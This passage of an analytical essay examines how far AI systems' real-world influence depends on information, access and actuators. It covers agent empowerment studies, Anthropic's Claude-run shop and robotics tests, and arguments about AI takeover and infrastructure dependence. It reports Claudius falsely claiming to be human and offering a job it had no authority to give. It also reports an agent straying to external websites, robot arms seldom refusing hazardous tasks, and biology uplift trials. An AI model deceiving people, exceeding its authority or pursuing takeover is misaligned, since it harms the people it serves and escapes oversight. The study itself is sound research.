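Here Δ*H* is the reduction in entropy, *X* is the initial state of the controlled system, and *C* is the state of the controller after its measurement. So each bit of information the controller gathers lets it reduce entropy by at most one bit more than open-loop control can.

The proof in the longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, shows why. Observing the system narrows down its possible initial states, removing *I*(*X*; *C*) bits of uncertainty on average. The controller then applies a fixed action to the remaining possibilities, as an open-loop controller would, so that action can remove no more uncertainty than the best open-loop action could. This step requires the open-loop term to be the largest reduction achievable from any starting distribution, not only the actual one.

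*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Earplugs reduce noise without detecting what it is. The headphones detect the incoming sound and produce an inverted copy, so they can reduce noise more, but only by using information about it.

Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a *controlled-NOT*, a logic gate that either leaves a bit alone or flips it. The bit could be a valve that is equally likely to be open or closed, with a button that switches it from one position to the other. The controller has two actions, "leave" and "flip", and is meant to get the valve closed. If it acts without detecting the valve's position, the chance that the valve ends up closed is 50% whether it leaves the valve alone, presses the button, or tosses a coin to decide. The open-loop reduction is therefore zero.

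If the controller can detect whether the valve is open, it presses the button only when the valve is open, so the valve always ends up closed. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, and the controller has gathered 1 bit, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the valve ends up open 10% of the time. The controller then gathers about 0.53 bits and reduces the entropy by the same amount.

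If the button is disconnected, the controller loses the "flip" action. It can still detect perfectly whether the valve is open, but it can only leave the valve as it is, so the entropy stays at 1 bit. The theorem's upper limit on the reduction is 1 bit, but the actual reduction is zero. In Touchette and Lloyd's terms, the valve is still perfectly observable but no longer controllable.

If the button instead closed the valve whatever position the valve was in, the controller could press it without any information and still get the full reduction. So an actuator can sometimes make up for a lack of knowledge. The strict version of the claim, that knowledge cannot make up for a missing actuator, is correct in this very small world.

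### Passwords

The theorem takes the set of actions as given, so the controller's knowledge of the valve never gives it a new button. In other situations, knowing something makes a new action available.

John Wentworth's *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock* asks whether a similar limit applies to influence, measured by a version of channel capacity in which the sender can observe something before acting. The conjecture was that observing *N* bits can raise this capacity by at most *N* bits. This holds for the valve, where seeing 1 bit raises the controller's capacity from 0 to 1 bit, but is false in general.

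The counterexample is a channel that can carry a million bits but is protected by a random 50-bit password. A sender who doesn't know the password has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of guessing it, and so gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. Knowing the password raises this to a million bits, a gain of about 20,000 times the 50 bits of information that produced it. This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because the theorem concerns how far a controller can reduce entropy, while the conjecture concerns how many different outcomes a sender can choose between.

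The example supports critics of the objection because the system gains access by knowing something. But the million-bit channel already existed, and someone had built a lock that responds to the right 50 bits. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (2023), a reply to Wentworth, adds the qualification that bits of knowledge become bits of optimisation only where the world is already set up to allow it. Nobody has set up the disconnected button that way, so no password will make it work, but ordinary computer networks contain many locks that open for anyone with the right string of characters.

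### Estimates for language model agents

Computing empowerment exactly requires a list of every state and action, which is impossible for an agent that reads and writes text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) describes a way to estimate a related quantity, *effective empowerment*, from records of what an agent did. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the agent's actions and the state a random number of steps later, calculated for the agent's actual behaviour rather than maximised over all possible behaviour. It therefore depends on capability as well as access, because an agent that keeps walking into walls makes little use of the exits available to it.

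The EELMA method first converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. It then trains small neural networks to pick out the true later observation from decoys taken from other runs. The networks do this once given only the present observation, and once given the agent's action as well. If including the action makes the true later observation easier to pick out, the action had some influence. EELMA estimates that influence as the average difference between the scores with and without the action.

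Song and colleagues tested the method in small worlds where they could also compute effective empowerment directly. In one, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini moves around a five-by-five grid containing boxes. When immovable boxes enclose the agent, it can only go back and forth between two squares, and its effective empowerment is very low. Effective empowerment is higher when there is an open route past the boxes, and higher still when the agent is enclosed by boxes it can push, since moving a box also changes the state of the world. Across these grids and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values, where 1 would mean that both put the states in the same order.

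Another experiment changed how well the agents could think while keeping the world and the available moves the same. When Song and colleagues stopped telling agents to reason in writing before each move, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. This is a small, measured example of ∂*E*/∂*c*, the gain from making better use of existing channels.

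The results on more realistic tasks are mixed. Song and colleagues compared four models in WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents. Estimated empowerment correlated strongly with task performance on three of the sites, at 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shop, there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page. Pooled across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored misleadingly high on the imitation Reddit because in about 40% of its runs it strayed to real external websites, where it reached many different states that didn't help with its task.

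They also tried customer-service tasks in which agents call software tools. In the airline version, estimated empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 bits for the smallest of three models to 0.74 for the largest. In the retail version, the order was reversed. All three models failed more than 90% of the retail tasks, and the smaller ones invented many different invalid commands, which produced equally varied error messages. The method counted this variety as influence because it treated each different error message as a different state.

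The most relevant experiment for the question of access involved a login page. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration site, so that an agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step managed this in 137 of 182 attempts. GPT-4o-mini with the same memory never did, and neither did GPT-4o without any memory in 20 attempts. Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, against −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information is never negative, but the estimate can be.)

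So the more capable agent reached a part of the site that the less capable one never did, although both started with the same connections. This is the password example on a small scale. But it is weak evidence about break-ins, because the task required the login and the agents' standard instructions give the address of the page with the credentials. The models are also old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones would probably fail less often.

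Song and colleagues note that their measure doesn't capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. That is a serious gap here because Cegłowski and his critics disagree most about people as a channel.

### Bits and stakes

More generally, the number of bits measures how many outcomes a system can choose between, not how large those outcomes are. A long conversation about where to go on holiday might carry thousands of bits and end with a family in Portugal instead of Spain. A line that can only open or close a dam's floodgates carries 1 bit per use, but could flood a town. So a defender of the limiting version cannot infer small effects from a low number of bits.

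Engineers can still check a narrow channel more thoroughly than a wide one. One bit allows only two outcomes, and they can examine both before they connect anything, but 20 bits allow about a million, and nobody will check them all. A one-bit system also cannot devise a new kind of disaster and have somebody carry it out step by step, so it can only do harm through something that people have already connected to the switch.

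Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' November 2026 paper shows that a high number of bits can be equally misleading. It examines how much power people keep when an AI assists them, but the mathematics applies to any agent. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three turns, and a robot decides what the person's controls are connected to. One option is a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. On each turn the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other option lets the person go directly to any one of the four goals on the first, second or third turn, or not at all, which gives 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. Empowerment is higher with the switchboard, even though the person can't achieve any of their goals with it.

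Their paper also describes an interface with two goals that delivers the right result 90% of the time. If somebody swaps the connections, so that asking for either goal produces the other, the person never succeeds. The result still gives an observer 0.9 bits of information about which goal the person was pursuing, the same as before the swap. Mutual information measures how reliably different requests lead to different results, but not whether those are the results the person asked for. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) similarly criticizes channel capacity for ignoring whether people attain their goals and the limits on their rationality.

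Empowerment still sets an upper limit on how many different goals an agent can reliably achieve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an agent needs at least log₂ *N* bits of empowerment to reliably achieve whichever of *N* separate goals it has. An agent with 1 bit therefore cannot reliably achieve each of four separate goals, though it may need to achieve only one of them.

### A toy model

To bring stakes and compliance back in, consider a toy model of an adviser that sends a single recommendation:

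effect = *p* × *q* × *V*.

Here *p* is the chance that the system chooses a message that would produce the target result, *q* is the chance that the person complies, and *V* is the size of that result in any chosen unit. In this model, *p* represents capability. Let *V* be 100.

| Chance of choosing well, *p* | Compliance, *q* | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
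| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 36 |

If nobody ever complies, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 adds nothing, as the strict version implies. If people comply one time in ten, the same change raises the effect from 5 to 9. If compliance also rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the effect rises by 31, from 5 to 36. Choosing better at the old level of compliance accounts for only 4 of that increase, and higher compliance accounts for the other 27.

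The limiting version is true in this model if *q* and *V* stay fixed and their product is small. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, the effect cannot exceed *qV*, which is 10 when *q* is 0.1 and *V* is 100. Perfect capability would therefore only double the original effect of 5. But if *V* were a million, the ceiling would be 100,000. So a defender has to keep systems away from recommendations with very high stakes, or show that compliance with those recommendations is close to zero.

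The model treats bad advice as harmless, allows only one attempt, and holds *V* constant, although a more capable system might find recommendations with larger consequences. It also assumes that compliance is unrelated to the quality of the advice. But an operator who checks each message against her gauges will comply more often with a system that is usually right, even if it doesn't try to persuade her. Compliance could instead fall if people became wary of a system because of its ability. If *q* fell from 0.1 to 0.05 as *p* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the effect would drop from 5 to 4.5.

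The central question for a system that acts through people is therefore whether *q* depends on the system's capability. One could test this by giving similar people advice from a weaker and a stronger system, with the same screen and supervision, and counting how often they follow each system's advice.

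## Software, money and machines connected to an AI

An AI doesn't have to persuade anybody if a program carries out whatever the AI outputs. In the toy model, compliance is then close to 1, so the effect depends only on how well the AI chooses and how much the program can change. Many language models already act on software this way. Some also handle money, and a few control machines.

### How a tool call works

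A *tool call* is a request that a model writes in a set format so that another program can carry it out. Suppose a developer wants a model to manage the prices in a small shop. The developer first gives the model a written description of a tool, which might have the name "set_price" and accept an item and an amount. When the model works out that the cola is too cheap, it writes a line such as

set_price(item: "cola", amount: 2.50).

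A program reads the model's output, recognises the format, and checks that the shop sells cola and that the amount is a number. It then logs in to the shop's database with its own account and changes the price. It adds the result to the conversation as text, such as "price changed" or "no such item". The model reads this and writes either another request or a reply to the user. AI companies usually use "agent" to mean a model that repeats this loop many times with little human input.

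The program that changes the prices is an actuator because no person decides each price. If the developer makes it wait for a manager's approval, the manager becomes an intermediary. The permissions on the program's account also limit what the model can do. If the account can change prices but not delete records, a request from the model to delete a record will fail however it is worded.

The model receives the result of each request and can use it to choose the next one. If a request fails, for example, the model can try a different one.

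Counting a model's tools is a poor way to measure its access. An engineer can list everything a "set_price" tool could do, but a tool that runs any code the model writes could do anything a program can do within the limits of the account.

### Writing code

Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September (Infobae, October 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. An engineer who now spent as many hours reviewing code as they spent writing it in 2024 would have about 1/45 as much time per line. Reading is quicker than writing, but probably not 45 times quicker, so presumably people check much of this code lightly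 or leave the checking to other programs.

Code also keeps working after the conversation that produced it has ended. If a model writes a script that reorders stock every night and an engineer installs it, that one approval creates an actuator that can place thousands of orders without another decision by either of them.

A model that can exploit software flaws to break into computers may also reach software that nobody has connected it to. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell whether the model was much more useful in practice for finding them.

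### A shop run by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Claude named Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* lists some of its tools, including web search, note-taking and a way to talk to customers over the office messaging system. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

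After the first phase, Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" to run a vending business. Claudius was good at finding suppliers and quickly located two sellers of Dutch specialities. But it lost money, partly because it sold tungsten cubes far below cost at employees' urging. At one point it also produced messages claiming to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models took over the role and received a customer database, a web browser, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and Claudius opened shops in New York and London. Capability and access changed at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius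 to research prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, which was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, which limited its value as a second check.

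Some of the remaining mistakes could have had legal consequences. An engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for January's onions, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. People stepped in each time, and people also delivered the goods and filled the shelves. Many customers were trying to trick Claudius, so an ordinary shop would probably see fewer such failures, but a shop with less watchful customers might also catch fewer of them.

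In a later experiment, Project Deal, Anthropic had Claude agents buy and sell real goods for its staff. One employee told their agent it could buy itself a present for under $5, and the agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The seller was also a Claude agent, so no person took part in the haggling.

### A robot dog, an arm and a drone

Connecting a model to a machine uses the same loop, with motors in place of a database. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 test in which eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, had to get two four-legged robots to fetch beach balls. Four researchers, chosen at random, could use Claude, while the other four had only the internet and each other.

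The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. This is an example of *uplift*, how much better people do a task with an AI than with other resources. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without it believed some incorrect claims online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. The trial had only two teams and lasted a single day, so it is weak evidence about the size of the uplift. But it suggests that connecting to unfamiliar hardware is a large part of the work.

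At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone because it also got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the new model took just under 10 minutes in total, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. The older model would not have been able to use the same cable and robot, so here greater capability let the AI use a physical connection that was already available.

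Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but without enough control to get it there. People using the manufacturer's controller had managed this with some practice.

How much a model can do with a robot depends heavily on what it is allowed to send. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), models moved a simulated arm in a kitchen by writing seven numbers at a time, receiving a new image and gripper readings after each set. Success rates on tasks such as putting a plate on the stove ranged from 0 to 5.5%. On a set of ten tasks, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it had a tool that let it point at a spot in the image and learn what was there and how far away it was.

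All the models did much better when they supervised a *pretrained controller*, a separate neural network that turns instructions and images into arm movements. On familiar tasks, the controller did even better alone, because the models often overrode its good suggestions. But on three new tasks that the controller never completed alone, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts.

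Legged robots were harder, and no model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. Balancing one in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every few seconds, so Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the models worked. They write that a model's real-world influence "can change by orders of magnitude" with the information it can access. In the earlier notation, *c* stayed the same and *a* accounted for most of the difference.

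Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports similarly mixed results for drones in mid-2026. Andon Labs divided the job of finding and following a person in an office into five parts, and set a baseline for each using algorithms its staff had written with help from coding agents. In ten simulated runs, Claude Fable 5 reached the baseline at least once on four parts, but its average score did so on only three. The remaining obstacle was turning video into an accurate map. On a real drone, the model followed its target more closely than the baseline algorithm did, but it flew into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

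These results went out of date quickly. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 2026, OpenAI's Astra had beaten the best specialised robot controllers at handling objects. The researchers also compared five recent Claude models' behaviour in written scenarios with their behaviour when controlling a simulated robot in the same situations. The models were nearly always safe in the written scenarios, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood what was around them. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. The result still illustrates that a connected system can be dangerous without being especially capable.

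Refusals offered little protection in a test with real robot arms. Robocurve, which published the test in September 2026, asked three AI systems to perform five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. The arm may still have failed at many of the tasks that the systems didn't refuse, so the refusal count measures what the systems would attempt, not how much damage they could do.

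### Hardware, software and cost

Researchers can test whether hardware or software limits a robot by changing only what controls it. The robot dog could nudge a ball home when a person held the controller, and the simulated arm completed far more tasks with a pretrained controller than when a language model moved it directly. In both cases, the limit was mainly the software. Similarly, 1X's humanoid robot NEO can load a dishwasher and fold laundry when a person wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it, so its hands are good enough for those chores.

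Robots aren't good enough for every job. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and today's grippers have almost no sense of touch. This matters for jobs such as tightening a bolt behind a panel, where a worker has to go by feel. Soft and floppy things are also difficult for robots to handle, and people still do nearly all the work of laying out the bundles of wire that go into cars.

Even where a robot can do a job, a person is usually cheaper. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform about three-quarters of physical job tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of all job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. In *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, the Korean journalist 최 (2026) gives the study's example of a welder. A robot with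 a camera can weld, but the job also includes moving large parts, climbing ladders and inspecting the result, and automating those tasks would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

The 40-year figure could be much too long. Engineers have traditionally had to plan every motion of a factory robot in advance, which can cost several times as much as the arm itself. A controller that could plan the motions would remove most of that expense. But forecasters have usually been too optimistic about robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away.

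Laboratories have a similar problem. In a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall also interviewed James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, who said automated laboratories can do only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be extremely expensive.

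This survey is some of the best evidence for the limiting version of the claim, although it recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. AI has become better at producing hypotheses, but the number of experiments has not kept up, so part of the benefit is delayed until the hypotheses can be tested. However, a better system could also choose which hypotheses to test first, and so get more out of the same number of experiments. A large backlog of untested hypotheses also gives people a reason to pay for more laboratories.

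### Power lines and servers

In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, May 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee draws a stronger conclusion from the state of robotics. He finds it plausible that AI will exceed human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then take over the world, because that also requires workers, infrastructure and natural resources. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible, but building one took tens of thousands of people and billions of dollars, and President Truman, rather than Szilard, decided how to use it.

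Lee adds that an AI that killed everybody would soon stop working, because large numbers of workers constantly repair the electricity and internet systems it would need. Few if any robots could mend an overhead power line, dig up a fibre-optic cable or replace a failed server, and the robots themselves need people to fix them. Lee therefore expects any takeover to happen gradually over decades, leaving people plenty of time to change course.

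One reply is that an AI would need only the industries that produce energy, chips, robots and the materials for them, and could do without the rest of the present economy, such as restaurants, schools and hospitals. If it could do any job that a person can do remotely, then by a rough classification of US job tasks, more than half of the labour in this smaller economy would be unnecessary or possible from a desk. Another 6% consists of operating machines such as cranes, and 8% of inspecting things or reading instruments. Only the remaining third requires movement and manual skill, and about half of that takes place in factories, which engineers can redesign to suit robots.

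Installation, maintenance and repair, the work that matters most to Lee's argument, make up about 6% of the total. Some of it would become unnecessary if workers or robots replaced broken parts instead of repairing them on the spot. On this view, building enough robots would take several years rather than decades, and people could still do the hardest jobs in the meantime.

But the share of labour that robots could do is a poor guide to whether the system could run without people. If robots could do 98% of the work and the other 2% included reconnecting damaged power cables, the data centres would still eventually lose power. The estimate also assumes an AI that can do all remote work, and it comes from sorting job descriptions, not from watching robots do the jobs. The reply is therefore a good argument that the dependence is temporary, but a much weaker one about how soon it would end.

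Even if an AI could never run for long without people, it could still harm them. Everyone in a city depends on the staff of its waterworks, yet one resident could poison the water. An AI might cause a disaster by mistake, as the simulated robot did with the knife, or because somebody had told it to. It might also have a goal that didn't require it to keep running. Even an AI that aimed to keep running could do a great deal of damage without killing the workers who maintain its power supply.

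Lee agrees that hackers can do physical damage, but he found the record reassuring. An expert he consulted named three attacks as the most significant of the previous 15 years: a computer worm that slowed Iran's nuclear programme, an attack that cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians, and one that closed a large American fuel pipeline for a few days. Lee writes that if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would still be a nuisance, not an existential threat. That would mean 20 attacks a year, and one like the Ukrainian attack would leave two million people without power. This would not end humanity, but "nuisance" seems too mild. Ukrainian workers restored the power within hours by bypassing the computers, which would be harder in a grid with more automation and fewer workers.

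### Why owners connect capable systems

Lee's remedy is that people should stay firmly in control of physical assets. Whether they do will depend partly on what it costs them.

Suppose a company uses an AI to place orders. Each correct order saves £10 of staff time and each wrong one costs £90. An employee can check the orders for £3 each and catches every mistake. If a fraction *p* of the orders are correct, the company's average gain per order is

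10*p* − 3 with checks, and
10*p* − 90(1 − *p*) without them.

When *p* is 0.9, the company gains £6 per order with checks and nothing without them, so it keeps the employee. When *p* is 0.98, it gains £6.80 with checks and £8 without, so it is better off letting the AI order directly. The AI only got better at its job, but this improvement in capability turned a channel with an intermediary into one with only an actuator, so d*a*/d*c* is positive in the earlier notation. The calculation leaves out losses to people outside the company.

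In *Project Pilot*, Anthropic recalls that people at first approved nearly every tool call a coding agent made, but within a few months trusted models to carry out long tasks with minimal intervention. Anthropic expects the same pressure to treat oversight as a burden once models can reliably control hardware.

Data on how businesses use Claude are partly consistent with this. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business uses through its programming interface followed an automation pattern, compared with about half of uses in the chat app. Capability also seemed to matter more than cost in what businesses deployed. But a company that connects Claude to its own software has usually already decided to automate something, so the 77% partly reflects who uses the interface. In a survey reported in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people whose use of Claude was most automated also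 expected AI to take on more of their tasks over the next year. This suggests that delegation may lead to more delegation, but these expectations don't show that people have given AI more access.

Other data show that access can lag well behind capability. In Anthropic's comparison, language models could theoretically do 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but people used Claude at work for 33%. The second figure leaves out work that people gave to other companies' models, but the difference is large. The gap fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations take a long time to adapt. Robots are a more extreme case, since they can do most physical tasks but are worth buying for very few.

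An AI can also be given access to tools and businesses before it can manage them well. Anthropic gave Claudius more tools after it had done badly, because Anthropic thought that a lack of tools was part of the problem. It opened the shops in New York and London when the business still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items. But Anthropic withheld one important tool, a means of payment, so that Claudius would always check with a person before buying anything.

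Greater capability can also lead an owner to give an AI less access. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Comparing the cost of checking an AI's actions with the expected loss from its mistakes can explain this. If a wrong action would cost a company £9 million instead of £90, a £3 check on each action would be worth paying for even if the AI were right 99.99% of the time, because the expected loss without the check would be £900 per action. However, this gives the company a reason to pay for the check only if it would bear the loss itself.

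## People who carry out an AI's advice

Many jobs that are hard for robots are easy for people, so an AI could get physical work done by telling somebody how to do it. In *Teleoperated Humans* (September 2026), the software developer Jeff Kaufman calls this "teleoperating" people and thinks it is a more realistic picture of the near future than robots. The people he has in mind mostly want the job done or are employed to do it, so the AI doesn't have to trick them.

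The toy model of an adviser multiplied *p*, the chance that the system chooses well, by the person's compliance *q* and the size of the result *V*. It assumed that anybody who complies succeeds. That is often false for physical work, because a person can follow good instructions and still drop the glass. With one more factor, the model becomes

effect = *p* × *q* × *s* × *V*,

where *s* is the chance that somebody who tries to follow good advice carries it out correctly. If people are willing, *q* is close to 1, and most of the loss between advice and action comes from *p* and *s*. Either the advice is wrong or the person's hands are not up to it. A more capable AI should raise *p*, but it can raise *s* only as far as better instructions make up for a lack of practice.

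### Satellite navigation and the App Store

Kaufman's most familiar example is satellite navigation. The software plans a route using live traffic information that no driver could memorise, and the driver follows its directions while steering and reacting to nearby cars. Driving is so common that companies found it worth building this software when AI was still weak, even though it took a great deal of human work. But the software helps only people who can already drive. Nobody could safely talk a beginner through a busy junction, because there is no time to explain and a mistake can kill someone.

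Kaufman's other example is his own attempt to sell a music app in Apple's Mac App Store, which has notoriously complex rules. He asked Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to walk him through the process. Claude Code worked out what needed doing, changed the app to fit Apple's restrictions, built it and wrote numbered instructions for the rest. Kaufman recorded a demonstration video that involved whistling, registered as a developer and tidied up the app's description. Otherwise he mostly followed the instructions on where to click. Apple accepted the app on the first attempt, without comments, which he is sure he could not have managed alone as a first-time Mac developer.

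Kaufman gave the task just enough attention to make sure he wasn't doing anything stupid, and he expects people to give even less as AI improves. If he is right, people will follow AI's instructions more readily as it becomes more capable, even if no system tries to persuade them, because checking good instructions is tedious. They would also become a weaker safeguard. But this is one man's experience with a low-stakes task, and Apple's reviewers examined the result before anyone could download it.

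Kaufman thinks teleoperation best suits jobs where the movements are fairly simple, timing is not critical, and employers pay mainly for knowledge and judgement. He suggests electricians, mechanics, healthcare technicians and inspectors. If novices in camera glasses could do 90% of a job, and that part were easy to separate from the rest, some of the former professionals could spend all their time on the other 10%. He expects the change to reach heating and air-conditioning technicians, who typically need no licence, before electricians, who do. It would reach surgeons much later, since their work is heavily regulated and mistakes are dangerous.

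Kaufman points out that apprentice electricians already learn by working under expert supervision. This is a reasonable argument that guided novices can do skilled work, but apprenticeships last for years, and the expert can physically take over. The argument therefore doesn't show how large *s* is for someone in their first few weeks with only an AI to ask.

### Novices in a laboratory

The most careful measurements of how much an AI's advice helps people come from biology, partly because researchers worry that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial, which took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had very little laboratory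 experience and worked there for eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before learning which group they were in.

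The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They knew the goal of each task but had no instructions, and their only training was in safety. They had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was the number of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

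Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have had no effect or even lowered the chance of success somewhat, but an effect much larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, similarly expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect" on the core tasks, because the difference there was not significant.

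The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. AI could help people get further without a detectable increase in how many finish if most people fail at the last step. Suppose that 80 of 100 novices with AI reach the last step of a task, compared with 60 of 100 without it, and that one in ten of those who reach it complete it. Then eight people finish in one group and six in the other, a difference that a trial of this size could easily miss. If a later model got half of those 80 people through the last step, 40 would finish.

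The trial was less sensitive than its designers had hoped. They had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. In a companion study, biologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 27% and 12%. So few participants in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is therefore good evidence against the large effect that many experts expected, but weak evidence that AI did not help at all.

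A large effect in the laboratory might translate into a smaller one outside it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Such an outbreak would require more than laboratory skill. The trial's participants, for instance, did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the separate tasks into one continuous project.

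A smaller experiment, with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gave better results for AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model completed every stage at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had completed every stage. A final test confirmed the right protein for three people with AI and two without.

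If AI had no effect, a first-attempt gap at least that large in its favour would appear about 26% of the time in groups this small. An expert also briefly helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that they can conclude little from the numbers, and argue that studies like theirs should focus on how AI helps or misleads people.

### Questions on a screen

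AI makes a much larger difference when novices only have to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

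A ratio can make a modest improvement look dramatic. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, reports that the novices were right about 5% of the time without AI and 17% with it. (Dividing these gives 3.4, so the figure of 4.16 presumably reflects a statistical adjustment.) The novices improved with AI but still got about five out of six problems wrong.

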